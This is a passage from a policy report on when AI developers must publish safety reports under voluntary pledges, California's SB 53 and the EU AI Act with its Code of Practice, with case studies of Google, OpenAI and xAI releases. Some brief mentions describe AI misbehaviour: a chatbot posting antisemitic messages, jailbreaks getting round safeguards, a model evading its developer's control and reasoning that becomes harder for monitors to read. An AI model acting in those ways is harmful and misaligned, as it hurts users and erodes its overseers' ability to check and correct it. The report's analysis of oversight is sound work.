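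The White House pledge is less clear because the word "current" in its scope clause is ambiguous. If the clause means the frontier of July 2023, as its examples suggest, GPT-4.1 was clearly beyond it, since it improved on a model that had itself succeeded GPT-4. On that reading, OpenAI broke its promise more plainly than Google did, because it refused to publish any report. If the clause means the frontier on the release date, the pledge did not require OpenAI to publish one. The developer's textual defence is stronger here than in the other three cases.

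OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 partly with o3 and o4-mini, which customers could not use until 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1 launched. But the White House clause gives "any currently released models" as its example of the frontier. Other released models were strong enough to support OpenAI's argument, though a developer with a better model in preparation could make the same argument about almost anything it sold.

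People had also been using GPT-4.1 for two weeks before its official launch, according to Willison. It was available under the codename Quasar on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Users didn't know whose model it was, so they couldn't have looked for a report even if OpenAI had written one.

Some safety results came out later, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported several scores, including 0.23 on an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) and 0.96 on jailbreak prompts written by people. These scores were useful to customers, but they didn't cover the dangerous capabilities Kahn and Nolan had asked about.

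### Grok 4, released without an explanation

xAI launched Grok 4 on Wednesday 9 July. Elon Musk, its founder, told viewers that the model was at postgraduate level "in everything", as recounted in Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). The day before, the company's chatbot had posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's presenters didn't mention the episode in their hour-long demonstration, and they released no safety report.

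Eight days after releasing Grok 4, xAI had still not published a safety report for it, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI said that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek usually published such documents, according to Futurism. Both men worked for xAI's competitors, but anyone could easily confirm that the report was missing.

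The date xAI published its model card for Grok 4 is less certain than the dates in the other cases. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "Last updated: August 20, 2025", 42 days after the launch, but that may not be the date it was first published. TIME wrote on 29 August, 51 days after the launch, that xAI had still published nothing, so either the magazine missed the card or xAI posted it later than the date printed on it.

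xAI seems to have offered no public reason for the delay. It could hardly have borrowed OpenAI's, having advertised the smartest AI in the world and written in the card that its models "push the frontier of AI capabilities". Nor did it call the launch experimental.

xAI, however, had made fewer promises. It never signed the White House commitments, so commitment 6 didn't apply to it. It had signed only the Seoul commitments, which promise openness but set no dates, so publishing late didn't breach their wording. Marks and Barak mostly accused xAI of departing from the industry's normal practice, and that charge is well founded. A more serious question was whether xAI had assessed the risks *before* deployment, as paragraph I of the Seoul commitments requires, and outsiders couldn't begin to answer it until xAI published the card.

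### The deadline for safety frameworks

The Seoul signatories' safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. By then twenty companies had signed.

At most twelve signatories can have met the deadline. METR counted only twelve companies with published frameworks as late as December 2025, and some of those may have published after the summit. At least eight signatories were therefore more than nine months late, which matches the number that the 2025 study of Chinese preparedness found without a framework. These counts depend on what qualifies as a framework, and a signatory might consider a general statement on responsible AI enough.

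Four of the twenty had joined only the week before the summit, so they had very little time to write such a document. Even if all four are among the eight that did not publish, the other four were among the original sixteen, which had nearly nine months.

Some of those companies may have thought the promise didn't apply to them. Under the last paragraph of the text in AGORA, references to models and systems cover only frontier AI. A signatory whose models trailed the leaders could argue that it had no models that needed a framework, which is close to OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1. That would be an odd argument from a company that had signed frontier AI commitments.

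It is hard to say how much the deadline changed what companies did. Some had published a framework before they signed, but the deadline may well have hurried others. Companies that ignored it faced only some bad publicity, and at least eight signatories evidently did not find that reason enough to meet it.

Developers could still change their frameworks after meeting the deadline. In April 2025, two months after the Paris summit, OpenAI revised its framework to remove persuasion, the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or actions, from the risks it assesses before a release. The Seoul pledge allows such changes if a company explains them publicly. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, had concluded that the largest developers had weakened key commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities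 grow* (2026).

### The three openings

Developers used three openings in the pledges: the status of the release, the status of the model, and the missing date.

Google and OpenAI postponed their safety reports by treating a later stage of access as the release that counted. This loophole appeals to developers because they name the stages. But neither company needed it, since OpenAI published a full system card on the first day of GPT-4.5's "research preview". A rule can close the loophole by basing the publication duty on who can use the model, as the parliamentarians proposed, rather than on what the company calls the release.

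The status of the model is the more serious problem, because a model outside the definition never gets a report. OpenAI itself decided that GPT-4.1 fell outside it, partly by comparing the model with its own forthcoming products. A fixed threshold would have removed that discretion, but it would also have covered some models that pose little risk and missed others that pose more.

The pledges' lack of a publication deadline helped all three companies, and xAI needed no other defense. It also protected Google and OpenAI where their other arguments were weak. A critic could show that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Research were public releases of significant models, but still could not show that either report was overdue. A deadline would have settled whether those reports were late, but it would not have resolved the dispute over GPT-4.1, for which OpenAI denied that any report was due.

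## Which event starts the duty: deployment, placing on the market or making available

In California, a report is due when the developer first makes a model available to a third party, unless that party gets access mainly to help develop or evaluate the model. In the EU, the duty starts when the provider first supplies the model on the Union market. Under either definition, a paid preview, whatever the developer calls it, can start the duty weeks before the general release. If only the developer's own staff use a model, the duty usually doesn't start.

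The two laws use similar words differently. In California, a developer "deploys" a model by providing it to others. Under the EU AI Act, a "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system, such as a bank running a chatbot, and what the developer does is called "placing on the market".

### California's definition of "deploy"

The California code, as reproduced on the legal research site Counsel Stack, defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This covers the usual ways of releasing a model, since customers who send prompts through an API are using the model, and people who download the weights can also copy and modify it.

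The definition doesn't require a minimum number of users, a payment or an offer to the public, so giving one outside customer a free trial counts as deployment. It also doesn't mention California. Read literally, it covers a sale to a single firm in Ohio, although a developer might dispute the state's power to regulate that sale. The law doesn't define "third party", so it is unclear whether a developer deploys a model by giving it to its own parent company.

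The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". Without this exclusion the law would be close to unworkable, because a large developer would have to publish its report before outside evaluators could start work, even though the report must describe how far those evaluators took part in assessing the model.

Some summaries of the law leave out the exclusion. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis that legislators received in September 2025, gives the definition without it. The law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) likewise describes the report as due before or when a developer makes a model available to a third party. A developer relying on either might think it had to publish before sending a model to outside testers.

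The exclusion is hard to apply because the law doesn't define "primary purpose". Customers in an early trial often do real work with the model while the developer studies how it performs. It seems too generous to exclude a whole sales trial because a company deciding whether to buy the model is "evaluating" it in the everyday sense. The exclusion makes most sense for people who help the developer find out what the model can do. If it covered every prospective customer, a developer could delay its report for as long as it called its customers prospective.

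What counts as deployment in New York and Illinois depends on each state's statute, so a developer can't rely on California's exclusion for testers if the other state's law has no such exclusion. New York's amended law resembles California's, so the event that starts the duty is unlikely to be very different there.

### Placing on the market in the EU

Under Article 3(9) of the AI Act, a provider places a general-purpose model on the market when it first makes the model available on the Union market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying the model for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays, so a free chatbot from a commercial developer counts.

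For signatories of the Code of Practice, this date is the deadline for the Model Report (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

Placing on the market means the first supply, so it happens only once for each model. If a preview in Germany counts, opening the same model to everyone a month later doesn't start a second period. Unlike California's definition, this one is also territorial, so a developer can sell a model in the United States for months without placing it on the Union market, provided nobody supplies it in the Union.

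The European Commission published its interpretation of "placing on the market" on 18 July 2025, in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. According to the summary in the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can place a model on the market through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or an application that contains the model. The Commission also includes models that a company uses only internally, if they are used for processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

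These last examples come from recital 97, in the explanatory text at the front of the Act. If a provider builds its model into its own AI system and puts that system on the market, the recital treats the model as placed on the market too. Otherwise a company could sell access to a chatbot and claim never to have supplied the model behind it. The recital exempts a model that the company uses purely for internal processes, provided they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that used an unreleased model to rank job applicants in Dublin would fail the second condition even if it sold nothing in Europe.

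Neither a recital nor the guidelines can settle a dispute, and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines still matter because the Commission will base its enforcement on them, as the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) points out.

### Research and testing before market placement

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development activity on AI systems and models before anyone places them on the market or puts them into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Under these two provisions, a developer can train a model, run it in its own laboratory and send it to outside testers without first preparing the documents that a market release requires.

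The exemption ends when the provider places the model on the market, so a developer can't use it to show that a preview was not a market placement. The first question is whether the developer supplied the model for use on the Union market in the course of its business. If it did, the exemption doesn't apply, even if the developer calls the supply a test. Otherwise, the exemption covers the testing.

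Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. It is uncertain how far this exception applies to models, for example when customers try a preview on their ordinary work. The Act defines such testing as the temporary testing of an AI *system* for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which suits a medical device better than a general-purpose model with many possible uses.

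California and the EU therefore both protect outside testing, but California's rule depends on why the third party has access, while the EU's depends on whether the provider has begun supplying the market. The two rules usually lead to the same result for a contractor paid to attack a model, but they can differ for a customer who pays for early access and sends back comments.

### One release under every definition

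Suppose Alder, the hypothetical company from the earlier example, releases a model in more stages. The year is 2027, when all three state laws are in force, and the model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Alder is a large developer and has signed the European Code.

- On 11 January Alder's staff begin using the model for their own work.
- On 8 February Alder gives access to twenty outside testers.
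- On 2 March it sells a preview to forty American business customers.
- On 16 March it opens the model to everyone in the United States.
- On 27 April it opens the model to customers in the EU.

Alder finishes its safety report on 20 April. It publishes the report that day and sends the AI Office its Model Report.

In California, the duty doesn't start on 11 January, because no third party has the model. The testers' access on 8 February falls under the exclusion if its main purpose is evaluation. Alder could weaken its position by letting the testers keep the model for their own businesses as a reward. The preview on 2 March is a deployment because forty companies are paying to use the model. Alder's report is therefore 49 days late. The public release on 16 March doesn't start a new duty unless Alder has substantially modified the model since the preview.

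In the EU the same Model Report is a week early, because the AI Office received it on 20 April and Alder first supplies the model on the Union market on 27 April. But if one of the forty preview customers ran the model in its Munich office, Alder would probably have placed it on the market on 2 March, and the report would be late. If an American customer built the model into an app and sold the app to Europeans, Alder would have to argue that it hadn't supplied the Union market itself. A clear contractual ban on European use would help that argument.

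| Instrument | Event that starts the reporting duty | Day for Alder's model | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Public release | 16 March, with no deadline | Alder could call that stage a public test |
| G7 code of conduct | Significant release | 2 or 16 March, with no deadline | Whether a sale to forty customers is a "release" |
| Seoul commitments | None for model reports | None | "Deploying" matters only for when Alder assesses risks |
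| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | First supply on the Union market | 27 April | A European customer in the preview, or internal use that serves or affects people in Europe |
| California SB 53 | First availability to a third party, except mainly for development or evaluation | 2 March | 8 February if the testers mainly use the model for their own work; 16 March if the preview is mainly an evaluation |
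| New York and Illinois laws | Deployment | 2 March if "deploy" has its Californian meaning | The definition in each statute |

The eight-week gap between 2 March and 27 April exists because the laws have different purposes. The AI Act regulates what companies supply in Europe, so its duty starts when the model is supplied there. The gap matters less if Alder obeys Californian law, because the AI Office could read the public report on 2 March. California requires no report for a model between the two compute thresholds, so the gap matters more in that case.

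### GPT-5.6 and its preview for trusted partners

OpenAI released three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, in stages much like Alder's. On 26 June 2026 it began a preview for "a small group of trusted partners" (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). The US government had asked for the limit, reportedly because of cybersecurity concerns, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* that the government had approved each of the roughly twenty partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation.

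General availability followed thirteen days later, on 9 July. The worldwide rollout was to continue over the next 24 hours, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026).

If the models exceeded California's compute threshold, the preview was probably a deployment. The partners were third parties who used the models through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI offered the models on commercial terms, with prices ranging from $1 per million tokens of input for Luna to $30 per million tokens of output for Sol (a token is a short piece of text). Each partner's agreement with OpenAI determined whether it could put a model into a product for its own customers, according to OpenAI's help page, *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. The law has no exception for access that a developer restricts at a government's request.

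OpenAI could still have made a serious argument for the exclusion. It said that it would continue testing during the preview and that it wanted to learn whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work. That required customers to do their normal work with the models, so the evaluation and the ordinary use were the same activity, and a court would have to decide which purpose was primary. But OpenAI had planned a wider launch and narrowed it when the government asked, so the preview looks more like a smaller launch than an enlarged test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) also describes the company as "initially deploying" the models as a limited preview, although this wording doesn't settle the statutory definition.

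The help page also mentions customers who had earlier "alpha access". If any of them used GPT-5.6 mainly for their own business, the Californian duty would have begun before 26 June. The exclusion would cover customers who were mainly testing it for OpenAI.

The European date is less certain. If OpenAI supplied even one partner in the EU, it placed the models on the Union market on 26 June. Otherwise it did so on 9 July, or on 10 July if the rollout took a day to reach Europe. OpenAI's announcement doesn't identify the partners or their locations. In it, OpenAI complains that such restrictions keep the best tools from "global partners who need them", which suggests that many foreign customers had to wait, but not necessarily all.

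OpenAI made most of these questions moot by publishing the preview system card on 26 June, the day the preview began. The company reported that all three models had reached its "High" capability level for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. The partners had this information on their first day, and everyone else had it thirteen days before they could use the models. On 9 July the company published the fuller version it had promised, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which added that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models but could also hinder harmless users.

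If OpenAI had waited until 9 July to publish its safety documentation, it would have met the White House pledge, because a preview for about twenty chosen organisations is hardly a public release. Under California's law, it would probably have been thirteen days late.

### Whether "preview" or "experimental" still postpones a report

Labeling a model "experimental" is no longer enough to postpone the duty, because under both the California and EU laws it depends on what the developer does with the model. If California's law had been in force and Gemini 2.5 Pro had been above its threshold, the law's definition would have covered the "experimental" version from its first day. The price of access doesn't matter either. On the same assumptions, OpenAI would have owed its Deep Research report from the first sale to Pro subscribers. The EU's duty would have started later, when OpenAI first offered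 the tool in the EU.

A developer can still postpone a report in California by changing the preview itself. It could give selected companies free access for a few weeks, set them tasks, collect their results and forbid them to use the model in their own products. Most people would accept that as an evaluation. Allowing the delay seems reasonable, since the developer would have to give up most of the commercial benefit of an early release. It is doubtful whether a preview counts as an evaluation if customers pay a reduced price, fill in a weekly survey and otherwise use the model as they like.

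Anonymous trials, such as OpenAI's trial of GPT-4.1 under the codename Quasar, are harder to classify. A developer could describe one as an evaluation, because it gets reactions from users who don't know whose model they are testing. But the users are mostly doing their own work, and none of them has agreed to be an evaluator. The European Commission also describes a provider as a company that places a model on the market "under its own name or trademark", and a developer might argue that a codename is neither. Accepting that argument would defeat the purpose of the rule, since people who don't know who made a model need information about it even more.

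### Models that only the developer uses

Under California's definition, a company could let thousands of employees use a model for a year without publishing a report on it, but would have to publish one as soon as it gave the model to a single customer. Contractors are a borderline case because they are legally separate from the company but may work alongside its staff. The exclusion covers a contractor who tests the model but might not cover one who uses it to prepare the company's accounts.

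California's legislators knew that a model could be dangerous before release. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and includes a model evading its developer's control. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish risk assessments for models they used internally. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the legislators removed that requirement. Large developers now send confidential summaries to the state instead, normally every three months.

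One argument for treating internal models differently is that nobody outside the company has to decide whether to buy or use them, which is the main reason for having a report ready on release day. Another is that a public report could reveal to competitors how far the company had advanced, and to thieves which weights were worth stealing. But outsiders can't avoid the risks by choosing not to use the model. If someone steals the weights or the developer loses control of the model, the people harmed may never have heard of it. And although the state can read the confidential summaries, independent researchers can't check them.

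The EU's rules cover somewhat more internal use, through the two conditions in recital 97, but the word "essential" leaves much to interpretation. If an unreleased model checks every message that Alder's public chatbot receives, the service depends on it, so the rules probably cover the model. If Alder's engineers use it to write code faster, Alder could still provide the same service without it, so the use is probably not essential. A model that generates training data for Alder's next product is the hardest to classify, because the product depends on the model's past output but can run without the model. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the EU compute threshold, even if they haven't released it, but this notification is separate from a safety report.

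A company could therefore keep its strongest model in-house and sell smaller ones trained on that model's outputs. California's definition counts the compute for a model's original training run and any later modifications, but doesn't expressly include the compute used to train a separate model whose outputs served as training data. A smaller model could stay below 10^26 operations and need no Californian report, even if much of its ability came from an undeployed model far above that threshold.

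## What the European Union requires, for whom and by when

A company that puts one of the most capable AI models on the EU market has to prepare documents for three groups. The AI Office gets a full account of the model's risks. Companies that build products on the model get a technical description. The public gets a summary of the model's training data, which is the only document about the model that the company must always publish.

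The AI Act itself sets few dates. The most important deadline comes from the Code of Practice, so it applies only to companies that have signed the Code's safety chapter. They must deliver the Model Report by the day the model goes on the market.

### Notifying the Commission

Under Article 52 of the Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". A company will usually know months before release that its model will pass 10^25 operations, so this first duty often arises before the model is finished.

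The notification must show that the model meets the condition, which may take little more than a figure for training compute. The provider can also argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but if the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. The Commission can also place a model in that category on its own initiative, for example when it discovers a model that the provider never reported.

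Outsiders don't see the notification, but the Commission must publish and keep updating a list of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, an annotated copy of the provision as it stood in July 2026. Trade secrets limit what the list may contain, so the Commission could presumably leave out an unannounced model. Readers of the list can learn that the stricter rules apply to a model, but not what its tests found.

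### Documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, including those well below the threshold for systemic risk. Each must write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office or a national authority "upon request" (European Commission, *Article 53*). A provider can therefore have complete documentation on release day and never show it to anyone if nobody requests it.

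*Annex XI*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. All providers must describe the model's architecture, its training data, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the compute used and the known or estimated energy consumption. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also describe in detail how it evaluated the model, with the results, and any adversarial testing.

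Downstream providers, the companies that want to integrate the model into their own AI systems, are entitled to a different set of information, though much of it overlaps with what regulators can request, such as the licence, the architecture and the type and origin of the training data. The European Commission's *Annex XII* also includes practical details such as the maximum size of an input and how the model works with other software. It leaves out compute, energy and, more importantly, evaluation results.

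A company building a medical chatbot therefore can't use Annex XII to demand the results of tests for biological weapons risks. It can rely on Article 53's more general requirement that the documentation give it "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. That should cover a known tendency to invent drug doses, but probably not tests of whether the model could help a terrorist. A hospital that buys the finished chatbot has no right to this documentation from the model's provider, since it isn't integrating the model into a system of its own.

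The Code's transparency chapter turns these duties into a Model Documentation Form. Each item is marked for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Signatories don't have to use the form, but they must have documented everything in it by the time they place the model on the market and keep old versions for ten years after that date. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a copy of the Code's text, each request from the AI Office must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. National authorities must request documentation through the Office.

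The deadline for answering downstream providers is firmer. On the day it places a model on the market, a signatory must publish contact details for requests. It must then reply within a "reasonable timeframe", and within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. The 14-day limit most clearly applies to extra information that a company requests, although artificialintelligenceact.eu describes it as covering the standard documentation too. On either reading, a company that starts building with the model on release day may work for two weeks before it gets an answer. If no answer comes, it can complain to the European Commission, which explains the procedure in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

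Providers that release a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare either set of documents, because anyone can inspect the model. The exception doesn't cover models that reach the threshold for systemic risk. A regulator can download the weights of a very capable open model but can't learn from them what the developer found when testing it.

### The summary of training data

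Article 53 requires providers to publish one document, a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, using a template from the AI Office. Open-source providers must publish it too.

The summary mainly helps people who want to know whether a company trained on their work. Recital 107 of the Act, which the European Commission reproduces in its notice on the template, refers to text and data protected by copyright and states that the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Article 53 does not require the summary to mention dangerous abilities or safeguards, so a company could publish an excellent one on release day without telling the public whether its model can help someone break into a power station.

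Article 53 gives no separate date for the summary. The duty falls on providers, and a company becomes a model's provider by placing it on the market, so the natural reading is that the summary is due by then.

### Article 55 and the dates that the Code supplies

Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The article doesn't mention a report on each model or a deadline for one.

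The Code fills such gaps, for example by setting deadlines for incident reports. Article 55 requires a provider to report a serious incident "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. Under the Code, a signatory must send a first report within two days if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, such as harm to someone's health or to property. Each period begins when the signatory learns that its model was involved.

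The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and the seven other experts who chaired its drafting, requires a framework covering the company and a Model Report covering the model, and gives dates for both.

### The framework before release

For each systemic risk, a signatory's framework generally defines measurable levels of capability, called tiers, and the safeguards the company would need at each one. The company must also estimate in the framework when it will build a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached. Few other documents in this field require a developer to put its own forecasts in writing.

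Under Measure 1.1, the signatory must have confirmed the framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission or two weeks before placing the model on the market, whichever comes first. The four-week deadline comes first when the release is more than six weeks after notification, which will usually be the case if companies notify as soon as they know a model will pass the threshold.

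"Confirmed" means that the framework has received the approvals that the company's own procedures require. Measure 1.4 then gives the signatory five business days to provide the AI Office with unredacted access. Even a signatory that uses all the time allowed must therefore give the Office its framework about a week before release. A week is a short time to examine a company's whole method of managing risk, but it's more notice than the Office is guaranteed for the Model Report.

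These dates matter most for a company's first model with systemic risk. A signatory that already has a confirmed framework can use it for the next model, as long as it keeps the framework up to date and sends the Office each update within five business days of confirming it.

### What the Model Report contains

The Model Report covers much more than the White House pledge asked for. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 set out its contents.

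Measure 7.1 requires a signatory to describe its model, including how the company trained it, how it differs from the company's earlier models and which versions will be on sale. The signatory must also explain how it has used the model itself, including to develop or oversee other models. It must supply the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything) and specify the principles the model should follow and the topics on which it should refuse instructions.

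Measure 7.2 requires the signatory to justify in detail its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, state the margin of safety it allowed, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The signatory must also describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision. This measure makes explicit the link between test results and deployment decisions that Ee and O'Brien found missing from the White House commitments.

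Measure 7.3 covers the evidence. A signatory must provide all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk, an account of how the company ran and scored each test, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Requiring samples is sensible because a score of 20 per cent on a hacking test can mean that the model is weak or that the test was badly set up, and an expert who reads the transcripts may be able to tell which. The signatory must also compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when testers have drawn out its abilities as fully as they can. Finally, it must describe its safeguards and their limitations, its security measures, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

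Measure 7.4 requires the signatory to attach any available reports by independent evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and to explain why it chose those evaluators. If it used none, it must show that it met the Code's conditions for not using any. In 2025 Google took 157 days to name the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A signatory that used outside evaluators would now have to account for them by the ordinary deadline, though only to the AI Office.

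Measure 7.5 covers developments that could change the risks from AI more widely. One example in the Code is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow, which would weaken any safeguard that relies on reading it.

Smaller companies may give less detail. A signatory may also write one report for several models, but only if its risk management for one model can't be understood without reference to the others. The three GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI launched together and described in one system card might qualify.

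A system card alone is unlikely to satisfy the Code's requirement for a Model Report. The Code lets a signatory deliver the report through a public link, so one document could in principle serve as both. But the version for the AI Office can't contain redactions, except those that national security law requires, and few companies would want to publish their security measures and their plans for the next six months.

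### Delivery by release day, or three weeks later

Measure 7.7 requires signatories to give the AI Office access to the Model Report "by the time" they place the model on the market. The Office doesn't have to approve the report first, so a signatory could send several hundred pages and start selling the model on the same day.

A signatory may delay the full report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report contains only the reasons for going ahead (Measure 7.2) and any wider changes in risk (Measure 7.5). For up to three weeks, the Office may therefore have the company's argument that the model is safe enough but not the test results that support it. The Code gives no criteria for good faith, so a company that plans a launch around the extra time is taking a risk.

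The extension doesn't postpone testing. Measure 1.2 requires a full risk assessment before the model is placed on the market, and Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable. Under Commitment 7, signatories also create the Model Report before placing the model on the market. Read strictly, this would let them delay only sending the finished report, which would make the extension nearly pointless because sending it takes almost no time. The drafters more likely meant to give companies time to finish writing up work they had already done.

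Fifteen business days are 21 calendar days if there are no public holidays, so the Code allows a delay almost as long as the ones critics attacked in 2025 over Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Research. However, a signatory must send an interim report to use the extension, whereas neither Google nor OpenAI had to give one to anyone.

### What a member of the public can read

The Act protects the confidentiality of what providers give the AI Office under Articles 53 and 55, and the Code extends this protection to the Model Report. Measure 10.2 of the Code commits signatories to publishing summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks".

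Measure 10.2 is better read broadly, so that publication can be necessary even though the AI Office already has the full report, at least for a model that has reached a new level of dangerous capability. A signatory could argue that publication is almost never necessary, since the Office can do the assessing. But if delivery to the Office were always enough, the measure would have no effect, and the drafters presumably meant it to have some. Under the Code's recitals, it should also be interpreted in a way that serves the purpose of assessing and mitigating risk. Independent researchers can hardly check a company's claim about a safeguard without knowing what the claim is, and customers can't guard against a weakness they haven't heard of. The company still makes the first decision about what is necessary.

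If a signatory publishes a summary of a Model Report, the summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The signatory may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. No summary is needed for a "similarly safe or safer model", one whose risks the company can show are no greater than those of a suitable reference model. Measure 10.2 also sets no deadline for publishing the summary, so a signatory could deliver its report to the AI Office on release day, publish the summary four months later and still meet every deadline in the chapter.

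| Document | Who receives it | Latest date | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification under Article 52 | Commission | Two weeks after the provider's model meets the condition, or the provider knows that it will | No, but the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk |
| Technical documentation, Annex XI | AI Office and national authorities | Ready at market placement; handed over on request | Only if the provider chooses to publish it |
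| Documentation for downstream providers, Annex XII | Companies that build on the model | Ready at market placement; 14 days to answer a request under the Code | Only if the provider chooses to publish it |
| Summary of training data | Public | Market placement, on the natural reading of Article 53 | Yes |
| Framework (signatories) | AI Office | Five business days after confirmation | A summary, where necessary |
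| Model Report (signatories) | AI Office | Market placement, or 15 business days later with an interim report | A summary, where necessary, with no date |

There is a good case for keeping the full Model Report confidential. It contains sample outputs from tests on dangerous subjects, and a company would describe its security measures vaguely if it expected them to be published. But the AI Office may be the report's only outside reader, and it was short of staff when the Code appeared. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting recommended expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments in frontier AI.

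Confidentiality is harder to justify for the date a report arrived, because the Office could publish that date without revealing a trade secret. Neither the Code nor Articles 53 and 55 require it to do so.

### A calendar for early 2027

A second hypothetical company, Birch, has signed the whole Code but has never built a model with systemic risk. On 28 December 2026 it realises that a last round of training will take its new model past 10^25 operations. It notifies the Commission on 11 January 2027, the last day allowed, and plans to place the model on the EU market on Monday 1 March.

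| Date in 2027 | What Birch must have done |
|---|---|
| 11 January | Notified the Commission |
| 8 February | Confirmed its framework |
| 15 February | Given the AI Office access to the framework, if it confirmed it on 8 February |
| 1 March | Completed its documentation, published contact details and the training-data summary, and delivered the Model Report or an interim report |
| 15 March | Answered a downstream provider that asked for information on 1 March |
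| 22 March | Delivered the full Model Report, if it used the extension |

Birch's framework is due on 8 February, four weeks after notification, because that is earlier than the other limit, which is two weeks before release and falls on 15 February. If Birch brought the release forward to 15 February, the framework would be due two weeks before that, on 1 February.

Birch's schedule is tight because it learned late that it would cross the threshold. A company that decided on 1 September 2026 to train a model of this size would have to notify the Commission by 15 September. If it notified the Commission on that day, it would need a confirmed framework by 13 October, more than four months before the March release. Its Model Report would still be due on 1 March.

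A customer who visits Birch's website on 1 March will find contact details and a summary of the training data. The website may also have information about dangerous capabilities, depending on how Birch interprets the word "necessary" and whether another law requires Birch to publish it.

Birch's work doesn't end on 22 March, since the Code also requires signatories to update their Model Reports.

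### Who signed, and what other providers must show

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission doesn't explain on that page why the number is lower.

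The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many Model Reports the AI Office receives, because many are small firms for which only the transparency and copyright chapters matter. The chairs wrote that they drafted the safety chapter assuming 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. They worried that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find another way to keep the rules aimed at the most advanced models. Otherwise the AI Office, which has few staff, would have to read reports on models that are no longer remarkable.

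xAI signed only the safety chapter. It therefore owes the AI Office a Model Report by market placement, like OpenAI or Google, but it must find its own way to show that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. This is a real change for a company that launched Grok 4 without a safety report the day before the Commission published the Code.

Meta publicly declined to sign the Code in July 2025 and isn't on the Commission's list of signatories. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list either, though that doesn't prove they refused to sign. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it.

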